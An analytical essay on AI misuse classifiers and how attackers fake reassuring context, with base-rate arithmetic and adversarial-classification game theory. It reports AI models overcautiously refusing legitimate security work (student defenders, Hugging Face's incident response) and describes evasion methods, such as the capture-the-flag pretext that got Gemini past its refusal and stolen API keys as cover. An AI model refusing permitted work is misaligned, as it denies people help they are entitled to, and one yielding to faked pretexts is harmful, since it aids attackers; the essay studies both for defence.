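# Misuse classifiers that take context into account, and attackers who fake harmless context

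## Misuse classifiers, flags and context

A misuse classifier is a program that scores requests, messages or files by how likely they are to be used for harm. Email providers use them to catch spam, antivirus companies use them to check software, and AI companies use them to check what people ask their models to do. When an item's score is high enough, the classifier flags it, and the operator (the company running the system) blocks it or sends it for review. Many flagged items turn out to be legitimate. Operators would therefore like to use context, the material around an item, to tell legitimate items from harmful ones, but attackers can supply context that makes a harmful item look legitimate.

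A developer who asks an AI system to look for security flaws in their own program would normally have the source code (the text the programmers wrote), the build files that turn that text into a working program, and the manual. Someone studying a stranger's product in order to break into it often has only the compiled program, which a computer can run but a person can hardly read. It seems sensible to treat a request with less suspicion when it comes with the fuller set of files, and at least one AI company does something close to this. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the classifiers on that model let users look for flaws in source code but block "binary-based" scanning, meaning scanning of compiled programs, because malicious actors are more likely to work that way.

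Still, much source code is public, and anyone can write a manual. Can such material lower a classifier's score without giving attackers a way to evade it?

The kind of task alone cannot show whether a request is misuse, because looking for flaws in code is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's description of its cybersecurity safeguards gives the example that defenders scan their own code for weaknesses to repair them, while someone else can run the same scan as the first step of an attack.

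### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, write the usual arrangement down compactly. From a program P the system extracts a list of measurable features, φ(P), such as the number of sections in the file or the functions it calls. The classifier f turns the features into a number, and the operator picks a threshold τ. The classifier flags the program if

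f(φ(P)) ≥ τ.

The same formula covers a spam filter or a classifier for requests to a chatbot, with different features.

Two numbers describe how well this works. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it flags. Take 10,000 requests to look for flaws in a program, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 4%. (These are made-up numbers, and the rest of the section keeps using them.)

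| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |
| Total | 486 | 9,514 | 10,000 |

More than four in five of the flagged requests are legitimate. This is mostly because harmful requests are rare, not because the classifier is bad. 4% of the very large group of legitimate requests outnumbers 90% of the very small group of harmful ones. The total number of flags is also plausible. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, by the analyst firm Forrester, relays Anthropic's statement that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026, intervene in under 5% of sessions. That figure covers sessions on every subject, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

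The operator can catch more harmful requests by lowering the threshold. If recall rises to 98% and the false positive rate to 12%, the classifier stops eight more harmful requests and 792 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the eight would have been. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes deliberately setting classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Retraining can also increase false positives. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding and debugging more often.

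Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the classifier has to better distinguish misuse from harmless use, for instance by using more information, and context is an obvious source.

### How a piece of evidence changes the odds

The value of a piece of information depends on how much more often it turns up in one group than in the other. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. Before anyone looks at a particular request, the odds that it is harmful are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. These are the prior odds. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how common it is among harmful items, divided by how common it is among legitimate ones. To update, multiply:

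new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The classifier in the table flags 90% of harmful requests and 4% of legitimate ones, so a flag is evidence that a request is harmful, with a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.04 = 22.5. It raises the odds from 1:99 to 22.5:99, a probability of about 19%. Counting from the table gives the same answer, since 90 of the 486 flagged requests are harmful.

A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds of harm, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. Reassuring context is context that lowers the score, and in a well-calibrated classifier it does so because its ratio is below 1. Suppose half of legitimate requests include full source code, but only a tenth of harmful ones do. The likelihood ratio for source code is then 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2. Among flagged requests that include it, the odds of harm fall to a fifth, from 90:396 to 18:396, or 1:22, which is a probability of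 about 4%. The absence of source code is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.90 / 0.50 = 1.8, and it raises the probability of harm for the remaining flagged requests to 29%.

An operator who now drops the flag whenever the chance of harm is below 10% will let through all 207 flagged requests that came with source code, of which 198 are legitimate and nine are harmful. The false positive rate halves, from 4% to 2%, while recall falls from 90% to 81%. Many operators would accept that trade-off. But the nine harmful requests get through even if no attacker has changed anything, and the ratio of 0.2 reflects people's present habits, which attackers can change.

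Multiplying the ratios for several pieces of evidence is also correct only if, within each group, each piece turns up equally often whether or not the others are present. The calculation above assumed that harmful requests the classifier flags include source code as often as harmful requests in general. Source code, build files and manuals break this rule because they tend to sit in the same folder. Once the source code is there, the build files add very little evidence. Suppose a classifier gives source code and build files a ratio of 0.2 each and multiplies both in. The result is 22.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.9, which cancels the whole effect of the original flag, largely because the classifier has counted one fact twice.

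### Three sources of context

So far "context" has meant source code and the material that accompanies it, but the term covers everything the classifier receives besides the item it is judging. In the running example, the item is the request to find flaws in a particular program, and the context includes the project files, the stated purpose and the status of the account. Item and context are harder to separate in older kinds of classifier. A malware detector usually receives a single file, without separate supporting documents. But that file can contain harmful code alongside a lot of ordinary code, and the ordinary code can make the file look harmless, just as a reassuring manual could.

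Who produced the context matters more than its format. Some context comes only from the requester, who may say that they own the program, that a client hired them to test it, or that they are a student. Such claims are easy to make whether or not they are true.

Requesters can also supply files as context. Files take more effort to produce than a sentence, and they contain details that someone could in principle check against the program. But a file rarely proves the thing that makes it reassuring. For example, Anthropic says all users may use its generally available models for "finding vulnerabilities in your own source code". Even when the classifier can see all the source code, it has only the requester's word that the code is theirs.

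The third source is what the operator knows independently of the request, such as the account's history or the result of an identity check. In describing its safeguards, Anthropic writes that riskier dual-use work, such as breaking into a system to test it, is legitimate or harmful depending on who is doing it and under what authorization. The company expects to block such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be trustworthy. Its Cyber Verification Program is a step in that direction. Security professionals who apply and qualify face fewer blocks, under separate tiers called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access.

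Verified context is context that someone has checked by means the requester does not control. Most of what an operator knows independently comes closer to this standard than anything the requester uploads, but some of it doesn't qualify. For example, an old account with a clean record may have a new user.

### What attackers control and what they know

Whether faked context works depends on the attacker as well as the classifier. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by what the attacker can control and what they know. Its list of capabilities includes control over the training data, the model, the source code, and the items that people submit once the system is running. An attacker who fakes context needs only the last of these. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), a study of Android malware detectors, likewise assumes that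 the attacker controls the sample but cannot alter the trained model or the program that extracts the sample's features.

Knowledge comes in degrees, and four of them are worth keeping apart.

An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier and can't see its outputs can still guess what looks innocent. The attacker can also train a stand-in classifier on similar data, find something that fools it, and hope that it fools the real one too. NIST notes that attacks often do transfer in this way. It also gives an example of guesswork, in which researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 that attackers had altered to mislead it. The attackers had used simple techniques such as cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimization.

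An attacker can use the classifier's yes/no answers to see whether an attempt passes, then adjust it and try again. These answers are hard to hide from users. Anthropic notifies people when it blocks a request to Fable 5, and an honest user would be rightly annoyed if it didn't.

Scores are more useful still, because they show whether a change helped even when the item stays above the threshold. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, reports a claim from other researchers that attackers who can query a classifier and see its labels or scores need no substantial knowledge of its features, learning algorithm or training data. But it adds that these attackers must still know what task the classifier performs and which changes to an item could affect its features. According to NIST, recent trial-and-error methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A script can easily send that many,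 although an operator who watches accounts might notice several hundred near-identical requests.

Finally, an attacker may know everything about the classifier, including its features, weights and training data. Few real attackers know this much. Researchers study the case because a defence that holds against this attacker should hold against the others, and because these details can leak.

### Adding, hiding and corrupting

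An additive attack is evasion that only adds harmless-looking content and leaves the harmful part intact. Herzog and colleagues put this as a condition on features. If E(z) is the set of features that the detector extracts from a file z, and T(z) is the file after the attacker has changed it, then

E(z) ⊆ E(T(z)).

Padding a file removes none of its original features. The attack succeeds if the original file scored at or above the threshold and the padded file scores below it. The evasion rate is the share of originally flagged harmful items for which an attack succeeds.

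Attackers have practical reasons to add material to a malicious program rather than remove it. A program may stop working if part of it is removed. Gimenez and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf tools can add sections to a program automatically, whereas removing some of the functions it calls requires the malware's source code, which a criminal who rents the malware may not have. An attacker can also add as much as the system will accept, because nobody looks at the inside of a compiled program, whereas someone who doctors a photograph to fool a classifier usually wants it to look unchanged to a human.

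An additive attack leaves the harmful part's large likelihood ratio unchanged. It adds harmless content with ratios below one until the combined odds of misuse are low enough to avoid a flag. Many classifiers do the equivalent by summing positive and negative feature weights, so enough harmless features can outweigh a harmful one that is still visible.

A different technique is to hide the harmful part. Malware authors can pack a program, which means compressing or encrypting it so that its real instructions appear only when it runs, or rewrite the code so that its purpose is hard to recognize. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) likewise lists obfuscation separately from attacks that manipulate the features a classifier relies on. Better unpacking tools would not help a classifier that misses a padded program, because the evidence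 that packing would have hidden was already available and other content outweighed it.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds doctored examples to the classifier's training data so that it learns the wrong weights. This requires some control over the training data, which an ordinary user who uploads a folder of source code with a request does not have. An additive attack does not require that control, and it can work even when the classifier operates as its designers intended and every weight fairly reflects the honest and harmful cases in its training data.

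## Why classifiers let context lower a flag

Misuse classifiers consider context because an honest request and a harmful one can have exactly the same wording. An operator could prevent attackers from exploiting faked context by having the classifier judge only the wording, but it would then treat both requests the same.

Suppose 1,000 people send an AI company the same sentence, asking it to look for flaws in a program, and 20 of them mean harm. A classifier that receives only the sentence must give every request the same score, so it either flags all 980 legitimate requests or misses all 20 harmful ones. Better training or a different threshold won't change this. Now suppose the classifier also receives the attached files and, as in the previous section's made-up rates, half of legitimate requests and a tenth of harmful ones include full source code. If it flags only the requests without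 source code, it catches 18 of the 20 harmful requests and avoids flagging 490 of the 980 legitimate ones.

The rules that classifiers help enforce also depend on context. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to look for vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorization. It permits the same work if the user owns or operates the system, has the owner's authorization, or is taking part in a bug bounty program, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. The permitted and forbidden acts can be identical, so a classifier that ignored context would enforce a different rule from the one Anthropic wrote. Anthropic acknowledges that a block does not by itself mean the user has broken the policy. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that the filter can detect that a request resembles an attack but not whose project it involves.

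Ignoring reassuring evidence also has drawbacks in malware detection, where researchers have measured them. For AI models, the main argument for using context is the number of honest requests that classifiers now block.

### Four categories and a safety margin

Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers on Fable 5 to sort requests into four categories. It published the list, with examples, in the summer of 2026.

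| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test it), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block, until the company can limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy |
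| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Context doesn't affect the first category. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as methods for evading antivirus software, but it blocks them anyway because they are far more useful to attackers than to defenders.

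Anthropic says that security professionals routinely carry out the activities in the second category, and that whether these are harmful depends entirely on context. But it blocks the whole category on Fable 5 because it has no good way to find out who is asking and under what authorization. Security professionals who want to use the model for this work must go through the company's Cyber Verification Program.

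Searching for flaws falls partly in the second category and partly in the third. Anthropic wants to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that only top experts could find, but let it find those that other models also find. That distinction is reasonable, but nobody knows before a search how obscure the flaw will be.

This uncertainty is one reason for Anthropic's safety margin, which covers much of the low-risk category. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifier can slightly misjudge a harmful request and still block it. The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a small success. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks, or prompts that get around a model's safeguards, reach only into the margin, where the model gives help that is unlikely to be dangerous. It counts the bypass reported by Amazon's researchers among these. Every model Anthropic tested, including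 much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit that Fable 5 had written.

When an operator can't tell honest users from attackers, it falls back on a safety margin that blocks some honest users too. If it had reliable information about who is asking and why, it could let more honest users through without letting more attackers through. This is the strongest practical argument for using context.

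Anthropic has since moved in that direction. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, the model follows the same rule as Opus 5, which allows searches for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.1 blocked less of this defensive work than Fable 5 did.

False blocks also fell more broadly. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users with Fable 5.1. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests of Fable 5.2, which was released in November. Anthropic describes that model's safeguards as equally strong. If they are, much of the earlier blocking was avoidable. But these totals don't separate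 the effect of the source-code rule from the effect of better training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from context.

### When students said they were authorized

Many users offer no source code, only a sentence about who they are. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how such sentences affect refusals. They collected 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organizers had authorized all of this work, so the researchers counted every refusal as a mistake.

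Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These percentages are a poor guide to how often a current model blocks defenders, because all three models date from 2024 and their refusals came mainly from their own training, whereas Fable 5 also has separate classifiers.

| Comparison | Refused | Refused | Kind of evidence |
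|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with attack vocabulary / without | 30.5% | 11.2% | Correlation |
| Prompts with a claim of authorization / without | 21.8% | 11.6% | Correlation |
| Prompts with a claim / same tasks, claim removed | 21.8% | 13.7% | Rewriting |

The attack vocabulary was eleven words such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The claims of authorization were phrases such as "blue team", the usual name for the defending side. Students who said they were on the blue team got almost twice as many refusals as students who didn't.

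On its own, this result could arise because students mention authorization more often for some tasks than for others. A student who wants a tool for guessing passwords may well feel the need to mention it, while one who wants help reading a log has no reason to. Refusals did vary a great deal by task, with the models refusing 34.3% of requests about malware analysis and none about log analysis. The result for attack vocabulary is open to the same doubt. Campbell and colleagues describe the prompts with and without such words as semantically equivalent, but they compared different prompts from different students, who may have wanted different things.

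The rewriting test avoids much of this problem because it is the only one of the three comparisons in which researchers changed the claim of authorization and measured the effect. They had a language model remove the claim from refused prompts while keeping the technical request and any attack vocabulary. The refusal rate on those tasks fell by more than a third, from 21.8% to 13.7%.

The experiment is still weak. Language models respond with some randomness, so a model that refuses a prompt once may accept it the next time. If the researchers resubmitted only refused prompts, chance alone would lower the refusal rate. They could have checked for this by resubmitting the same prompts unchanged, but they don't report doing so. In the one example they print, the rewriting changed the student's stated purpose as well as the claim.

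The samples are also small. The published percentages imply that only about 6% of the prompts, some 140, contained a claim of authorization, and that the rewriting removed around eleven refusals. Campbell and colleagues also report that prompts combining such a claim with attack vocabulary had the highest refusal rate in the data, 50%, but by the same arithmetic there were only about ten of these prompts.

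The labels are also rough. A program counted answers as refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, it marked 50% as refusals, while three of the researchers, checking by hand, marked 35%, so the true refusal rates are probably lower than the published ones. Another keyword search identified claims of authorization. Its list included "our network", "competition" and "defender", so a question about Microsoft Defender, the Windows antivirus program, would presumably have counted as a claim of authorization.

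The study gives good evidence that these models often refused legitimate work, and fair evidence that saying "I'm authorized" did not help. The evidence that it made things worse is suggestive at best.

### Misunderstanding or sensible distrust

Campbell and colleagues consider the result a failure and propose two explanations. The claim may alert the model that the request is sensitive, or the model may have learned that people who try to trick it often say they are security researchers. In either case, they argue, the model fails to treat authorization as what matters. In real security work, authorization is explicit, tied to a person's role and auditable, and a model ought to be able to act on it.

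But the models in the study had no role to look up and nothing to audit. They had only a sentence, which anyone could have typed, so in that respect they were right to give it little weight. Anthropic seems to take this view of its own models. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts "unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Opus 5. It describes this, along with greater cooperation with misuse, as part of a slight step backwards.

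Distrust explains only part of the result. It would justify ignoring the claim, but the claim should raise the score only if it is more common among harmful requests than among legitimate ones.

It is quite possible that a claim of authorization makes a request more suspicious. By the researchers' keyword test, about 6% of the competition prompts contained such a claim. Most people who are allowed to do something don't announce it. If the same rate holds for honest users in general, and more than 6% of harmful requests contain such a claim, a well-calibrated classifier should treat it as a mild warning sign. The competition data can show how often models turn away honest users, but they contain no harmful requests, so they can't show how often attackers make such claims, which is also needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

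The two readings are also compatible. A model can be right to distrust a user's claim to have permission, while the system around it is at fault for giving honest users no better way to show that they have it. One of the students' refused requests was for a tool that would try default passwords on every web application in a network, which falls into Anthropic's high-risk category. Using the tool was fine in the competition but would be a crime on someone else's network, and a user the model doesn't know could only express that difference by saying they had permission.

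### Complaints about false blocks

Security workers began complaining about Fable 5 within a day of its release in June 2026. PoweredByAI's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, who said the model rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US had expected a false positive rate of roughly 5% but found it was far higher, often because of routine terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly catalogued flaw.

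The 5% figure in Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), covers sessions on every subject and is not a false positive rate. If 4% of sessions concerned security and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the average could still be under 5%. Both the company's figure and the practitioner's experience can therefore be accurate.

The best-documented case came in July, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team tried to analyse logs of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The team first tried commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2,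 an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign uses, so this was a false positive by the company's own standard. More context may not solve the problem, since the surrounding material here was genuine and itself triggered the safeguards.

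Others have moved to open-weight models. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from July, relays complaints that even verified users get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, said that law-abiding specialists were drifting towards Chinese open models such as the GLM family. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense said that his company uses local systems to look for flaws, but it does so to keep the material in-house and might do the same even if commercial models never refused its requests.

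In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), posted in November, a frustrated software engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, but then the safeguards stopped the work, and he finished the job with GLM 5.3. The post collected more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News, which suggests that the frustration is common. But as Cornelißen notes, it describes one person's experience, and it doesn't name the Claude model involved.

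Some critics go further and argue that false blocks make everyone less safe. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that refusals take time from defenders in the middle of an attack, while attackers pick a model that doesn't refuse. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that open-weight models are only months behind and that attackers are unlikely to use services where dedicated teams watch for them. This is a serious argument where open models can already do the job, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face. It is weaker for the rare flaws that only the strongest models can find, because an attacker can't get that help from a weaker model. Hugging Face had more reason than most to object to safety measures on commercial models, but wrote that its experience was not an argument against them.

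These reports show that false blocks happen, that they affect tasks Anthropic means to allow, and that some defenders leave as a result. They can't show how common false blocks are, because people who got the help they wanted rarely write about it, and attackers who were rightly blocked don't write about it at all. Cisco Talos advises security teams to measure their own refusal rates but gives no rate itself. Better evidence that the problem was large comes from Anthropic, which admitted from the start that it was blocking harmless requests and then twice cut the blocking substantially.

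We can learn even less from the complaints about whether context would have helped. The engineer in November says he "provably" controlled his product, and he probably could have proved it to a person. The verification program was open to him, but he balked at the wait, the loss of data-retention exemptions and the demand for his passport or ID. Without verification, he could only tell the classifier that the product was his, which anyone else could also claim.

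## When reassuring context becomes a way past the classifier

If a classifier gives weight to what an honest user says or uploads, an attacker can say or upload the same thing. The argument that this lets attackers through has five premises:

1. The classifier's score falls when the reassuring context is present.
2. The attacker can supply that context.
3. Supplying it costs the attacker less than the misuse is worth.
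4. The harmful part still works with the context around it.
5. The attacker can find out, or guess, which context helps.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Gemini, Google's AI model, to find weaknesses in a computer system that someone had already broken into. Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag competition, where people practise attacks on systems set up for the purpose, and Gemini gave information that could help exploit the system. According to Google, the attacker kept using this pretext for several weeks.

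Google points out that the same prompts would have been harmless coming from a real contestant. It has since disabled the attacker's accounts and strengthened both its classifiers and the model. The refusal may have come from the model itself rather than a separate classifier, but the argument applies to both.

### Where the argument can fail

The attack works only if all five premises hold, so a defender needs to make just one false. Each premise holds for some attackers and kinds of context but not for others.

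Context doesn't always make a request look harmless. The students who claimed authorization got more refusals than the others, and Hugging Face's genuine attack logs set off the safeguards. An operator can also use a monotone classifier, whose misuse score can never fall when content is added. This prevents attackers from lowering the score with fake context, but also prevents honest developers from lowering it by attaching their project files.

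Attackers can't supply every kind of context. Someone who wants to break into a commercial product usually doesn't have its source code, and nobody can quickly create a ten-year account history. Operators want verified context because they can safely rely on context that attackers can't obtain or fake.

But attackers can steal reassuring context that they can't produce themselves. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who attacked European parties and media for a month using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let programs use an AI model. A stolen key provides what Anthropic calls "cover", because the activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner.

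The effort of faking context deters people who have little motivation. Someone who is idly curious may give up after one refusal. If faking the context takes more effort than the misuse is worth, the attacker won't do it, and the classifier will keep catching the request. But typing a false claim takes almost no effort, and a language model can write a plausible manual in about a minute. AI has also made other kinds of evasion easier. Anthropic's report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it went undetected. The agents saved the group the same kind of labour, though they were evading antivirus software rather than Anthropic's classifiers.

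The assumption that the harmful part still works is safest for malware, which does the same damage however much unused material surrounds it. But a language model's answer depends on the whole prompt, so someone who pretends to be doing an exercise may get an answer suited to an exercise, with simplified steps or a toy target. The attacker then avoids being flagged but gets less than they wanted, and the evasion rate overstates the damage. Google's case suggests that the pretense doesn't always make answers much less useful, since the attacker found the competition answers useful enough to ask for more.

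Operators can also limit what attackers know by keeping a classifier's workings secret and banning accounts that probe it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, measured how many queries a simulated spammer needs when a filter gives only yes/no answers. The median ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the spammer could try. An AI company would almost certainly notice 9,000 similar requests about breaking into a system. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the spammer could not even begin, because no permitted swap of words changed the verdict.

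Attackers who can't probe have to guess. Guessing is easier than you'd expect from these numbers, because Lowd and Meek's spammer was looking for a disguise that took close to the fewest changes, while a real attacker needs only one that works. Reassuring context is whatever honest users tend to have, which is rarely a secret. Companies also publish some of the rules, as Anthropic did with its four categories for Fable 5. Hiding the rules would make guessing harder, but honest customers would then have to guess too.

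### Ten thousand requests

The effect on a classifier can be very large. In a new example, also with made-up numbers, 200 of 10,000 requests are misuse, and all the requests look alike apart from their attachments. Project files accompany 80% of the legitimate requests and 10% of the misuse, and the classifier flags every request without them. Attackers then learn the rule and attach project files to 95% of the misuse.

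| | Files attached: let through | Files missing: flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests | 7,840 | 1,960 | 9,800 |
| Misuse before attackers adapt | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Misuse after attackers adapt | 190 | 10 | 200 |

Recall falls from 90% to 5%, while the false positive rate stays at 20%. Honest users still face 1,960 false alarms, but the number of correct flags drops from 180 to 10. The operator may not notice, because total flags only fall from 2,140 to 1,970, which could even look like a small improvement.

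The likelihood ratios show what has happened to the evidence.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Files attached | 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125 | 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19 |
| Files missing | 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 | 0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25 |

Missing files used to multiply the odds of misuse by 4.5. Now they cut the odds to a quarter, which makes them weak evidence that a request is legitimate. Of the requests without files, 99.5% are legitimate, compared with 98% of all requests. But the classifier still flags exactly these requests. If the operator flagged 1,970 requests at random instead, it would catch about 39 misuses, roughly four times as many as the rule catches.

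The rule was sensible given the data the operator had when writing it, but it failed because attackers responded to it. Retraining on the new data doesn't solve the problem, since a classifier that followed the new ratios would flag requests *with* files. It would catch 190 misuses but raise 7,840 false alarms, and attackers would stop attaching files. If attaching files takes no effort, this cycle can end only when attackers attach them as often as honest users do, 80% of the time. Both ratios are then 1, and whether a request has files no longer helps distinguish misuse from honest use.

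### Classifier against Adversary

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, analysed this kind of contest as a game, which as far as they knew nobody had done systematically before. One player, Classifier, sorts items into malicious and innocent. The other, Adversary, can alter only the malicious items, and loses something with each alteration. Classifier gains from correct verdicts and loses from wrong ones, while Adversary gains when a malicious item gets through. Each player knows the other's possible gains and losses.

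Their Classifier starts out as naive Bayes, the standard type of spam filter at the time. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of all the words in a message, or equivalently adds up their logarithms. The amount by which the total exceeds the threshold is the gap. Adversary looks for the cheapest way to close it:

minimize the total cost of the changes, subject to: total fall in score ≥ gap.

If the cheapest disguise costs less than success is worth, Adversary uses it. Otherwise the message goes out unaltered.

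This makes the premise about cost precise. Let r be the largest fall in score that any change buys per unit of cost, and let V be the value of getting through. Dalvi and colleagues show that Adversary will leave the message alone if

r < gap / V.

Suppose a request scores 6 points over the threshold, and faking context lowers the score by at most r = 0.2 points per dollar. Disguising the request then costs at least $30, so someone who values the misuse at $20 won't bother. If some reassuring context is free, r has no upper limit and the condition offers no protection.

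In the simplest experiment, Adversary could only add words. Each added word took 1 point off its score and each spam message that got through added 20, so it could add up to 20 words to a message without a net loss. The test data contained 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after Adversary had padded them.

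Dalvi and colleagues then built a Classifier that expects the padding. When it receives a message x′, it works out which original spam messages Adversary would have turned into x′, and adds up their probabilities:

P(receiving x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that Adversary would send as x′.

Under this rule, a message full of innocent words looks suspicious if removing a few of them leaves typical spam. The new Classifier missed only 93 spam messages, about as many as the old one had missed before spammers altered their messages. It flagged no legitimate messages, while the old one had flagged two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that Adversary's tampering can help Classifier. Spammers who adapt rarely send unaltered spam, so a slightly spammy message without padding is probably legitimate. In the same way, the absence of project files became evidence of innocence.

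This recovery is impressive, but it happened under ideal conditions. Adversary played exactly the strategy that Classifier was built to expect, the smallest disguise that would get past a naive filter. A spammer who added a few more words than necessary would produce messages that the calculation doesn't cover. In practice, the operator also has to guess what attackers know and what resources they have, a problem that Dalvi and colleagues leave to later work.

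They also let the game continue for many rounds, with Adversary learning from the new Classifier's verdicts each time. In the word-adding version, the two sides never reached an equilibrium, a state where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Classifier's results alternated between two levels. Words that Adversary used heavily stopped counting as innocent, so Adversary dropped them, and after a while they counted as innocent again. Still, the Classifier designed to account for tampering did much better than the ordinary filter in every round. An operator can therefore gain a good deal by anticipating the attacker's next move, even if the contest never ends.

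### Weighing context by what it costs to fake

Dalvi's classifier is designed to detect disguised inputs. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) instead ask which rule an operator should announce if everyone will respond to it. Their introductory example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their home, because this number predicts success. Parents who know this can improve their child's chances by buying books that nobody reads.

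In this game, Jury publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) Contestant. Contestant has features x and can change them to y at a cost c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant changes its features if some accepted y costs less than 2 to reach. Jury's payoff is the probability that its decision is correct for Contestant's *original* features. Unlike in Dalvi's game, honest people can change their features too.

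The main result concerns costs that Hardt and colleagues call separable:

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

In the simplest case, c₁ and c₂ are the same function and measure how expensive a state is, so going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that gets arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any classifier could achieve against contestants who respond this way. For general cost functions, they prove that finding a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

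The algorithm works because Jury can ignore everything except cost. If two sets of features have the same cost, a Contestant who can reach one can reach the other, so Jury gains nothing by treating them differently. The best rule is then a single threshold on c₂, set high enough to account for the cost people will accept to pass it.

This means the weight given to a piece of reassuring context should depend on how hard it is to fake, regardless of how well it predicted honesty before anyone had a reason to fake it. A stated purpose takes no effort to fake, so it should get no weight. Even the best rule may perform poorly, though. If all the available context takes no effort to fake, Jury can only accept everyone or reject everyone.

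Suppose an operator measures project files by the hours it would take to create them from nothing, and passing the classifier is worth four hours of work to anyone. Attackers start with no files, so if the operator requires four hours' worth, they have no reason to make the effort. A developer with a 20-hour project passes without doing anything, but a beginner with a one-hour project has to add three hours of material that serves no other purpose. Now suppose passing is worth 30 hours of work to a determined attacker. To keep that attacker out, the operator has to require 30 hours' worth of files, which is more than even the developer with the 20-hour project has.

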